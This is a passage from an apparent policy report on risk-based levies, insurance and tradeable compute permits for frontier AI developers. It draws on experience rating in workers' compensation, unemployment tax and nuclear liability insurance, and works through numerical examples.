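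The premium may not explain all of the effect. Construction firms reduced their claims most, by 15% more than other construction firms by the third year. Some building projects accept bids only from contractors whose mod is below a certain level, and a mod of 1.25 or more may trigger a safety inspection in California. A contractor with a bad mod could therefore lose work as well as pay more. This suggests that an AI developer might care more about a bad rating if it also lost contracts because of it.

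The reduction also varied with employer size, though not as expected from the formula. Claims fell 8% more among medium-sized employers, 5% more among large ones and 2% more among small ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small employers may lack the money to improve safety, while many large ones may already pay for much of their own losses through policies with large deductibles.

Evidence on employers that receive a mod for the first time is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that claims fell 17% more at newly rated employers than at similar unrated ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that losses were 6% to 9% lower among small Californian businesses that became experience rated, according to WorkCompCentral, a trade publication.

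Many older American studies had no direct measure of how far a firm's premium depended on its own record, so they used the firm's size instead. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, studied 25 manufacturing industries. He reasoned that when states raise benefits, injuries should rise less in large firms, because large firms pay for more of their own claims. But Campolieti and colleagues point out that large firms may be safer for other reasons, such as spreading the cost of safety equipment over more workers.

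### What the reviews conclude

Reviews have mostly found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (Tompa, Trevithick and colleagues, 2007) found moderate evidence that injuries fall when premiums depend more heavily on an employer's claims record, and strong evidence that they fall when employers actually receive citations and penalties for breaking safety rules. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) again found moderate evidence, with six studies linking the introduction of experience rating to fewer injuries and seven linking stronger rating to fewer and less severe injuries.

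Other reviewers are more doubtful. *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems* (Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues, 2012) criticised many statistical studies for drawing large conclusions from indirect measures. A later review of all kinds of workplace safety measures, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), found no clear evidence that economic incentives work, though it left out some of the studies covered by the earlier reviews.

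Inspections also seem to have a modest effect. A meta-analysis cited in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (2026), a German review, found that inspections reduced the odds of a compensation claim by about 4%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Californian results, but it suggests that charging employers by their record is no substitute for enforcing safety rules.

Most of the research on experience rating comes from the United States and Canada, so European evidence adds little to this picture.

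### Are employers preventing injuries or hiding them?

An employer can lower its mod by preventing injuries, but also by discouraging workers from claiming, paying small medical bills itself, contesting claims or bringing injured people back on light duties. Researchers call these other methods "claims management" when they are legal. "Claims suppression" means keeping a genuine injury out of the record.

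If the whole claim counted, reporting a $2,000 medical bill would cost the large employer in the table above about $2,700 in extra premium over three years, so it would save money by paying the doctor itself. To discourage this, most states that use NCCI's formula count only 30% of a claim that involves medical care but no wage payments, which would reduce the extra premium to about $820. California excludes the first $250 of every claim for the same reason, as its rating bureau, WCIRB, explains in *The first $250 of every claim is excluded*.

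Other states leave the incentive in place or even encourage employers to act on it. Washington L&I gives a discount to employers without claims for lost wages, and it encourages firms to protect that discount by keeping injured workers on salary. This may help the workers, who keep their jobs and full wages, but it also makes the workplace look safer on the employer's record than it is.

The strongest evidence of claims management comes from Ontario, which adjusted premiums at the end of each year and by larger amounts than British Columbia did. Research summarised in the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C.* (2016) found that firms with more to gain or lose had fewer lost-time claims but more claims without lost time. They also had more denied claims, more permanent injuries with no recorded time off work, and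 more claims that reopened after the employer's financial responsibility had ended, a pattern that fewer accidents alone would not produce.

Ontario strengthened its experience rating in 2004. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, studied 21,558 firms and found that most types of claim fell afterwards. But claims were already falling before the change, and the researchers thought the uneven pattern of results might reflect firms managing claims and costs. Injured Workers Online, which campaigns for injured people in Ontario, argues that experience rating works against safety.

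British Columbia's records also contain weak evidence that employers suppressed claims. The average cost of a medical-only claim rose by $41 after rating began, a large increase on an average of $83. This would happen if employers stopped reporting the smallest claims, though rising medical prices could have had the same effect. Campolieti and colleagues note that earlier research found experience-rated employers in Ontario were more likely to appeal against claims.

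Zhang and colleagues interpret the larger fall in lost-time claims in California as a sign that employers prevented serious injuries. Lost-time claims are harder to hide than a visit to the doctor, which supports their interpretation. But an employer can also turn a lost-time claim into a medical-only claim by giving the worker desk work.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to hide, but they are so rare that studies of individual employers can seldom detect a change. The firms in British Columbia had about one death a year for every 18,000 workers. Campolieti and colleagues estimated that deaths fell by 13% after rating began, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a large fall or a large rise.

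The best-known result on deaths concerns workers' compensation as a whole. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that American workplace death rates would be over 20% higher without it. They inferred this from how death rates varied with benefit levels in 1982, so their estimate does not separate the effect of adjusting premiums to each employer's record from the effect of making employers insure at all.

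An AI levy based partly on reported incidents would face the same trade-off, because developers could leave minor incidents out of their reports and catastrophes are too rare to base rates on.

### A tax on employers that lay people off

American employers also pay a state payroll tax that funds unemployment benefits, usually on only the first part of each worker's yearly wages. Every state adjusts an employer's rate based on how many of its former workers claim benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Unemployment Taxes and SUTA Dumping*. New employers, which have no claims record yet, may pay less than the standard 5.4%, but no less than 1%.

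This should discourage layoffs, because an employer that lays off more people pays more tax later. But states cap the tax rate, which weakens the incentive for the employers with the worst records. Suppose an employer has 100 workers, the state taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's wages, and the highest rate is 6%. The employer's tax is at most $60,000 a year. If each layoff costs the state $8,000 in benefits, ten layoffs a year cost $80,000, and the other employers in the state have to cover the remaining $20,000. An eleventh layoff would not raise the employer's tax. Labour economists have argued since the 1970s that the system subsidises industries that lay off workers regularly, such as construction.

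*Payroll Tax Incidence* (2023) compares states that raised the maximum tax with states that did not. In construction, the average tax rate in the first quarter of the year rose by 0.83, 1.1 and 1.0 percentage points over the next three years, relative to the other states. The increase came mainly early in the year, before workers had earned more than the taxable amount. The old maximum had evidently limited what employers with many layoffs paid. These estimates cover tax payments and do not show whether employers then laid off fewer people. An AI levy with a maximum multiplier would have the same weakness as a capped tax, since a developer already paying the highest rate would save nothing by avoiding further risks.

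### Moving staff to escape a bad record

Some employers have avoided high unemployment tax rates by moving their workers to another company, a practice called SUTA dumping after the State Unemployment Tax Acts. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, described one method in 2003. An employer with a high rate sets up several new companies and moves a few workers to each. The new companies pay tax on this small payroll until they earn the lowest rate. The employer then moves most of its staff to them, so its bad record no longer determines the tax on those workers' wages.

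If the employer in the example above cut its rate from 6% to 1% this way, it would save $50,000 a year. The California Employment Development Department describes a simpler version, in which a company transfers the workers it intends to lay off to a subsidiary, so that the layoffs damage the subsidiary's record instead of the parent's. The state loses revenue at first. Over several years, most other employers pay higher rates to make up for it, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of State Implementation of Section 303(K) SSA*.

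Congress responded with the SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004. It requires states to transfer an employer's record along with its workers when the same people control both companies. It also stops newcomers from buying a business mainly to acquire its low rate. States must impose meaningful civil and criminal penalties on people who knowingly break these rules or knowingly advise others to break them.

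Similarly, in workers' compensation, an employer must report a change of ownership within 90 days, and NCCI generally transfers the old record to the new owner. NCCI also calculates a single mod for businesses with the same majority owner, on the principle that the owner is responsible for safety in all of them. A levy on AI developers would need a rule like this to stop a company from moving its riskiest work to a subsidiary with a clean record.

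## How do insurers rate nuclear plants that almost never fail?

Insurers rate American nuclear plants by their size, their location and what inspectors find, because serious accidents are too rare for a claims record to be much use. This makes nuclear insurance the closest existing example of practice rating for disasters. The ratings seem to match other expert judgments about which plants are well run. But they change a plant's costs so little that regulation and the owner's fear of losing the plant probably explain more of the safety record.

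### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Electricity companies in the 1950s hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could have bankrupted them. Insurers had no accident record to base prices on, so they pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover. This was at least four times what they had ever offered another American industry, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

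A nuclear disaster could have cost far more than private insurers would cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act required operators to buy private insurance, promised up to $500 million of government money on top, and limited total liability for one accident to the sum of the two. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a charge that the owners of all large reactors would pay only after an accident. The change was complete by 1982, though the government's promise still covered small reactors.

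The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts for 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million per site |
| Shared charge | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge, if the first two layers may not be enough | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all |
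| Anything above that | Nobody, unless Congress provides more money | No set amount |

If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay about $15.8 million per reactor towards the rest.

The shared charge is not risk-rated. Every reactor of 100 megawatts or more owes the same amount, however well its owner runs it (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the charge does little to reward care. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core somewhere in the United States at about 0.5% a year, or roughly 1 in 19,000 for each reactor. Even if every such accident used up the whole shared layer, an owner that halved the risk at its own reactor would save only about $4,000 a year in expected charges, and most of the benefit would go to the owners of the other 94 reactors.

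The limit on liability also means that premiums don't reflect the full damage from the worst accidents. Compensation for the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit of about $16 billion. An American operator pays no premium for damage above the limit, so insurers have no reason to estimate how likely it is.

### A fee set by size and a premium set by inspection

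Under the Act, the government charged for its original promise of $500 million by the size of the reactor, at $30 a year for each megawatt of thermal capacity (the heat a reactor can produce). The owner of a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal capacity, enough to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, paid $90,000 a year. The fee was the same whether the plant stood beside a city or in a desert, and whether its staff were careful or careless.

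The private pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), considers more than size. Arceneaux and colleagues, who took much of their account of the insurance from ANI itself, list what its underwriters (the staff who set terms and prices) look at:

- the type of reactor, its purpose and its power
- the number of people and the value of property nearby
- the strength of the containment, the structure that should hold in radioactive material after an accident
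- the plant's operating history, including radioactive releases, unusual events and its record with the regulator.

A reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also compares each reactor's operating history with those of all the others it insures, and gives a credit or adds a charge. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes its engineers' plant visits as a source of information for rating and a chance to recommend improvements. ANI turns the engineers' findings into an Engineering Rating Factor, which Trout describes as a way of adding surcharges to a plant's base premium.

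The underwriters rely on judgment rather than calculations from past losses, because they insure only a few dozen sites and have seen almost no large claims. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial plant, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well below the $140 million of cover they had sold.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) bases refunds on the claims record of the whole industry. It puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve, holds the money for ten years and then refunds what is left after the industry's claims. Operators got back 21.5% of their 1989 reserve payments and 92% of their 2008 payments.

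These refunds probably weaken the rating's effect. Suppose a poor rating adds $200,000 to a plant's premium. If ANI shares out refunds in proportion to what each plant paid, and returns 70% of the whole premium as it did for 2008, the plant will get $140,000 of that back. The poor rating then costs it $60,000, plus ten years' interest on the $140,000.

### Do the ratings identify the worse plants?

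The best evidence that insurers' ratings reflect how well plants are run comes from John Gudgel's doctoral dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022). As Trout reports it, the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with the NRC's reports on plants and with a usually private safety index compiled by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. Inspectors from three different organizations thus seem to agree on which plants are better run.

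The three groups do not work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ANI counts a plant's NRC record as part of the plant's operating history, so its ratings should resemble the NRC's findings even if ANI's own engineers notice nothing new. The correlation would be stronger evidence if ANI had marked plants down before the NRC found problems.

The plants also differ little by the regulator's measure. In 2019 the NRC recorded 422 inspection findings and judged more than 99% of them to be of very low safety or security significance.

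Nobody can check ANI's ratings against accidents either, because there have been almost none. The FDIC, by contrast, could count how many banks in each category failed. ANI's ratings may measure the risk of a disaster, or they may measure tidy management, which is easier for inspectors to see but may not go with a lower risk.

### Why rivals agree to inspect one another

Nuclear companies also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual, so when one member has an accident, the others lose money. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to carry insurance for cleaning up their own sites, because it feared that some could not pay. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and the NRC lists NEIL as the only company selling this cover. NEIL also carried 27% of the liability risk that ANI insured in 2019.

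*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how NEIL protects its members from each other's carelessness by requiring them to join INPO, which the industry founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, sometimes with engineers on loan from other companies, and passes on good practice. It has no legal power to close a plant, but it can embarrass the people who run one. In one case, a company's managers ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO went to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

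Companies normally have good reasons to keep competitors out of their plants. Trout thinks nuclear operators let them in because of peer pressure, the constant threat of stricter regulation, and the knowledge that an accident at any plant would turn the public against them all. Reddy, in an essay on nuclear insurance as a model for AI, adds the shared charge, which gives each owner a stake in the safety of every other plant. At the 0.5% yearly chance of core damage, and if each accident used up the whole layer, the charge would cost an owner at most about $790,000 a year per reactor on average. That gives owners a reason to care about other plants, but Congress created the charge four years before the industry founded INPO, so the Three Mile Island accident and the fear of what regulators would do next probably mattered more.

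Cooperation was also easier because most American power companies had a regional monopoly when INPO began, so they risked losing few customers by letting in another company's engineers. Trout proposes a similar mutual for AI developers, but they sell competing products to the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would have more to lose from an inspection by a rival's staff.

### What did insurers' prices imply about the risk?

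An insurance premium implies a rough probability of an accident. If an insurer charges $1 million a year for $500 million of cover, and expects an accident to cost it the full amount, it breaks even at an average of one accident every 500 years.

*Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the NRC, examined what it would cost to insure the dismantling of reactors. It estimated the chance of an accident from the history of American reactors, the prices of existing nuclear insurance and the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. According to Trout, the insurance prices implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The Reactor Safety Study had put the figure at one in 20,000. Trout also reports that a 1992 NRC review of the accident record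 found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

The government's figure came from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the chains of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step from records of equipment and operators, and multiply the probabilities along each chain. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 50 years, all its backup generators then fail to start 1 time in 500, and the staff fail to restore power in time on half of those occasions. The chance of an accident by this route is then 1 in 50,000 a year.

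The method lets engineers estimate the likelihood of a disaster they have never seen from records of small, common failures. It goes wrong if they overlook a chain of events, or if one cause produces several failures at once. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Estimates for real plants remain very uncertain. When operators assessed the danger from earthquakes, fires and similar events in the 1990s, their results varied by several orders of magnitude from plant to plant, partly because they used different methods and assumptions.

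However, the comparison gives the insurers too much credit. The government published its estimate in 1975, before the Three Mile Island accident. The insurance prices date from 1981, two years after it, when American commercial reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years in total. Insurers who divided one accident by that experience would have reached a figure close to 1 in 400 without any special insight into reactors.

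A premium covers expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty as well as expected losses, so dividing it by the cover exaggerates the risk. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, which would imply that insurers expected to lose the full $500 million once in 455 years. If they later return 70% of the premium, as they did for 2008, the figure becomes about 1 in 1,500. Neither is a plausible estimate of the risk, given that the NRC's current figure for any damage to a reactor core is about 1 in 19,000. Chernick and colleagues used a model of how insurers set premiums, which may have removed some of this error. They worked mainly with cover for damage to the plants themselves.

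The record since 1981 also suggests that the insurers' figure is too high for later reactors. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since then without another core-damage accident. At the insurers' rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, about ten accidents would be expected, and the chance of having none would be well below 1 in 1,000. The insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, and the industry may then have become much safer. Their price was also an average for all plants, but a levy that rewards care must distinguish safer plants from riskier ones. The 1981 study did not test whether insurers could do that.

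Insurers have since become more willing to bear the risk themselves. ANI's members kept 31% of the liability on each policy in 1998 and 66% in 2019, passing the rest to other insurers. Trout reads this as a sign that insurers grew more confident in their own ratings. But the cover they offer has not kept up with inflation. The $60 million they offered in 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, and the most they would sell in 2019 was $450 million.

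### How much is a good rating worth?

A good rating is worth very little compared with what it costs to run a plant. If a poor rating added a quarter to the average $1.1 million premium, the owner would pay an extra $275,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $45 per megawatt-hour brings in that much in about six hours.

Major repairs cost far more than any discount could repay. Replacing a steam generator, which uses the reactor's heat to make steam for the turbines, can cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to people in the industry whom GAO interviewed. Even at the lower price, a yearly discount of $275,000 would take about 1,800 years to cover the cost. A discount might persuade an operator to improve a checklist or a training course. NEIL's premiums add to the incentive, but even if its surcharge for a poor rating were ten times the $275,000 discount, it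 would equal less than three days of sales.

Regulators can impose much larger losses. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. At the price used above, a 1,000-megawatt reactor idle for two years would lose nearly $800 million in sales.

An owner can also lose its plant in an accident. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, about 14 times what the insurers paid to the public, and the reactor never ran again. A nuclear operator therefore has a strong reason to prevent an accident even if it ignores the harm to its neighbours. An AI developer may not have the same reason, because its model could do great damage elsewhere while its own offices and computers remained intact.

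Gudgel's dissertation, which also covers pollution and hospital computer security, concludes that insurance can improve safety. This is plausible for nuclear power, but the effect of insurance is hard to separate from that of other changes. After 1979 the NRC tightened its rules, the industry founded INPO and insurers continued their inspections. These measures applied to every plant, so there are no uninsured or unregulated reactors for comparison. The size of the sums suggests that regulation did more than premiums. The insurers' engineers may still have helped by giving advice, and they had access to the plants because operators had to buy insurance.

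### What an AI rating would lack

Nuclear insurers have had a long time to learn about a technology that changes slowly. Every power reactor now operating in America is either a pressurised-water or a boiling-water reactor, and most have run for decades, so engineers can apply what they learn from problems at one to others. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so an inspector's findings about one model may not apply to the next.

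New designs also worry the nuclear regulator. In 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the Price-Anderson Act for only 10 years rather than the usual 20, mainly because companies were about to deploy advanced reactors (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). Congress instead extended it to 2065.

Reddy also argues that physics limits the ways in which a reactor can fail, whereas researchers understand AI failures poorly. Reddy adds that investigators can usually trace radiation back to a plant, but if criminals used an AI model's advice as one of many steps towards a biological weapon, a court might struggle to decide how much the developer was to blame. Nuclear insurers regard the record of past incidents as too thin to calibrate their models, although Reddy counts it as an advantage. They benefit instead from data on pumps,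 valves and generators, which fail often enough for engineers to use their failure rates in risk assessments. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

Nuclear insurers also work alongside a strong regulator. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and has built its own risk model for each operating reactor, so ANI can start from the regulator's findings and add its own. The United States has no agency that licenses and inspects frontier AI models. Anyone rating their developers would have to collect most of the evidence themselves and would have no official findings to check the ratings against.

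## What levies and fees have been proposed for AI developers?

Researchers have proposed four main schemes that would tie a frontier developer's payments to its risk: a fee for each training run, a duty to share the cost of a rival's catastrophe, tax credits backed by penalties, and tradeable permits for computing power. The schemes differ most in who would judge the risk, since AI has no counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Only the permits would clearly cost a developer less if independent evaluators judged it safer.

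### A fee for every training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government promise to pay for AI disasters too large for private insurers, and charge developers a compulsory fee each time they train a large model. The fee resembles a premium because it buys this promise, but Trout also describes it as a Pigouvian tax. For disasters that would destroy the government too, the promise would be worthless and the fee would work purely as a tax.

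The fee would apply to training runs above a threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of calculations in the run multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer's algorithms use them. A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a yearly survey. If the experts put the chance that a run of a certain size would cause a $200 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $20 million. A developer could not train a new frontier model unless it had answered the latest survey.

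Trout prefers a survey to inspections because he doubts officials could learn as much about the risks as developers know. He expects a survey to cost less, and a developer could say how dangerous it thinks a model is without revealing the technical secrets behind that opinion.

Trout criticises the old federal fee on nuclear reactors because it rose only with a reactor's size, but his own fee has a similar fault. His sample question for experts is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A careful developer and a careless one would therefore pay the same for training runs of the same size. If the careful one convinced the experts that AI had become safer, its rivals would get the same discount. The government could instead ask about each developer separately, but outside experts would then need to know how each developer works, which is hard to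 find out without inspections.

### How the survey would reward honest answers

Governments can usually wait to see which forecasters were right and then reward them, but this does not work for rare catastrophes. Lehmann points out that experts have little reason to care about a reward due after a global disaster (*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, 2024). Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum (Prelec, *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, 2004), a scoring rule that pays people immediately, based on how their answers compare with one another's.

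Each expert gives an opinion and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An opinion scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), an answer that 50% of people give scores well if the group's average prediction was 25%, and badly if it was 75%.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the rule to train language models to flatter users less. For a yes/no question, their version gives each respondent the sum of two scores:

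*information score = ln(share who gave the same answer ÷ average predicted share for that answer)*

*prediction score = s × ln(p ÷ s) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − s))*

Here *s* is the share of respondents who answered "yes", *p* is this respondent's prediction of that share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The average is a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

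Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a training run carries more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. If the evidence is alarming, 60% of experts will conclude "yes", compared with 20% if it is reassuring. All of them know these figures and consider the two cases equally likely before they study the evidence.

An expert who concludes "yes" takes that as a sign that others will too. "Yes" is three times as likely when the evidence is alarming, so this expert now thinks there is a 75% chance that it is, and predicts that 50% will answer "yes". An expert who concludes "no" puts the chance at 33% and predicts 33%. If the evidence is in fact alarming, the scores are:

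| | 60 experts who answer "yes" | 40 experts who answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Their prediction of the "yes" share | 50% | 33% |
| Share who gave the same answer | 60% | 40% |
| Average predicted share for that answer | 42.5% | 56.1% |
| Information score | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Total | +0.32 | −0.49 |

The experts do not know which case is true when they answer. If the evidence is reassuring, "yes" gets an information score of −0.59 and "no" gets +0.24. An expert who has concluded "yes" can therefore expect +0.11 from an honest answer and −0.19 from a dishonest one. An expert who has concluded "no" can expect +0.05 and −0.28. Both can expect a higher score from answering honestly, even if they expect to be in the minority.

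### Why the survey might fail

According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the guarantee of honesty requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and whose opinions are related only through the facts they are judging. But AI experts start from very different beliefs and read much of the same research. The rule also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so if nearly all the experts sincerely underestimate the danger, the fee will be too low.

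Developers have a strong reason to give low answers because their answers help set their fees. Trout's first remedy is much larger survey payments, which would be expensive. In the example, a respondent who believes "yes" expects to lose 0.30 points by answering "no". If that answer would cut a developer's fee by $500,000, the government would have to pay more than $1.6 million per point to keep the developer honest. At that rate, each of the 40 experts in the table who honestly answered "no" would lose about $800,000. Few independent experts would take part unless the government set much smaller stakes for them.

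Trout's other remedy is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could still agree to give low answers, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, because honest answers would raise its rivals' fees. A developer might also exaggerate the risk to raise those fees further.

Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. For a related scoring rule, *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example in which 28 of 100 respondents are enough to profit by lying together. Frontier developers are too few to form such a group alone, but they might form one with experts who depend on them for research funding or jobs.

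The scoring also stops working if respondents can look up what others think, so Trout would ban participants from running their own surveys just before the official one. But surveys of AI researchers' views on catastrophe are already public, and government publication of each year's results would help respondents predict the next year's answers.

Trout says the available studies fit the theory, but he wants more tests. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 scoring rules of this kind and finds the evidence for them sparse and weak, mainly because respondents rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. He does not yet recommend them for policy.

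Simpler rules may work better. Lehmann describes an experiment in which 1,284 people made forecasts, and some learned that they would earn more if their predictions matched those of a group of proven forecasters. Their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people who received no reward for accuracy. This rule is easier to explain than Prelec's, but it would need a reference group that governments could trust on AI catastrophes, and nobody has a track record of predicting those.

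### The matching fund for safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which each developer has too little reason to fund because its rivals benefit too. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions by a formula called quadratic financing:

*total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²*

Each *c* is one developer's contribution. If four developers give a project $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours projects with many supporters because wide support suggests that the research helps the whole industry.

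A developer could cheat by sending its $4 million through four front companies, which would raise the project's total to $16 million. Developers could also agree to support one another's projects. Trout acknowledges both problems and says the fund would need basic defences against them.

He also thinks projects would need little vetting, since developers would choose the ones that lowered their fees. That seems optimistic, because developers might prefer research that also improved their products. The fund would need a spending limit, because the top-ups could be large. If five developers gave one project $10 million each, the government would owe another $200 million.

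### Sharing the cost of a rival's catastrophe

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a plan under which developers would pay nothing until a catastrophe happened. The developer that caused it would then pay what it could, and the other frontier developers would cover the rest in proportion to their estimated risk. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, borrowed the idea from the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

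If a developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $30 billion, its rivals would split the remaining $70 billion in proportion to their risk scores. Four rivals with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would pay $28 billion, $21 billion, $14 billion and $7 billion. Unlike the shared charge on nuclear plant owners, these payments would depend on risk, and Friedman describes no limit on them.

Friedman suggests calculating the risk scores with a formula based on computing power, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. He compares this with the FDIC's charges on banks, but the FDIC's formula includes examiners' judgments of how well a bank is run. Friedman's three measures all reflect size, so a developer could reduce its share by shrinking but not by testing its models more carefully, unless the government added measures of safety to the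 formula.

The plan would still give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. If a rival had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaving $70 billion unpaid, a developer with a 30% share would face an expected cost of $21 million a year. It would gain from anything that made its rivals safer, including sharing its safety research. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another and perhaps insure one another. He notes that large American law firms do so despite competing for clients, and suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law.

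Sharing the cost could also create moral hazard. Friedman's main safeguard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer runs out of money. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company close to an important safety discovery, or leave its technology to a less scrupulous buyer. Alternatives include a fixed damages threshold, or treating the rivals' payments as loans to the responsible developer.

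Friedman also argues that judgment-proof developers, who can't pay the full damages they might owe, already have a reason to be careless because their victims bear the unpaid losses. His plan would shift those losses to rivals, who are better able than victims to object.

The plan still depends on courts finding developers liable, as Friedman accepts. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, several times the combined 2025 net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

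### Tax credits for safety research and penalties for unsafe developers

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes using the tax system to make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. The proposal starts from the belief among American policymakers that strict rules would help China win the race to build AI. The paper estimates that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe.

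In his review of an earlier version of the article, Narotzki, a tax scholar, describes four parts:

- Developers would receive tax credits for safety spending that they could document, such as research on controlling models or tests of how well models resist attack.
- People and businesses that bought AI products meeting recognised safety standards would also receive a credit, as buyers of energy-efficient appliances do.
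- Developers that failed to meet the standards would pay rising tax surcharges, and could have to repay earlier credits if their systems caused serious harm.
- The money from these penalties would fund independent safety research and better safety tests.

The tax credit for safety research is modelled on an American credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, which companies would otherwise neglect. A rare-disease drug must eventually satisfy a regulator, but safety research has no comparable test of success. With a 25% credit, a developer that spent $100 million on safety research would save $25 million, and so would one that relabelled $100 million of ordinary product testing as safety research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that tax officials would struggle to tell the difference, but would start with broad categories of spending and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures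 would favour research that makes models more powerful.

A tax credit for safety spending makes precautions cheaper, but doesn't make it more expensive to train a dangerous model. It would also shift part of the cost of safety from the developers that create the risk to taxpayers. The credit is worth little to a start-up that makes no taxable profit, unless the government pays it in cash or lets the company use it in later years.

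The penalties would make developers pay, but a surcharge for breaking safety standards is closer to a fine than to a levy on lawful conduct. Making developers repay credits after a disaster has the same weakness as legal liability, since they may have no money left. The penalties would also be an unreliable source of research money, because they would raise less as more developers met the standards.

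### Tradeable permits weighted by risk

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) makes the most direct proposal for charging safer developers less. A regulator would limit the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits for it. Each developer would need more or fewer permits depending on the results of independent evaluations, an adjustment Christoph calls a risk multiplier.

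Suppose the regulator issues 900 permits and two developers each want to use 500 units of computing power. One has a multiplier of 0.6 and needs 300 permits, while the other has a multiplier of 1.2 and needs 600. If the riskier developer improves its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 0.8, it needs only 400 permits and can sell the other 200.

The regulator chooses the number of permits and the market sets their price, whereas with a levy the government sets the price and developers decide how much to train. In a carbon market, a fixed number of permits also fixes the amount of pollution. Under this scheme, the computing power that the permits cover would depend on the ratings. For example, 900 permits would cover 750 units of computing power if every multiplier were 1.2, but 1,500 units if every multiplier were 0.6. Overly generous evaluators could therefore let the industry double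 its training without the regulator issuing another permit.

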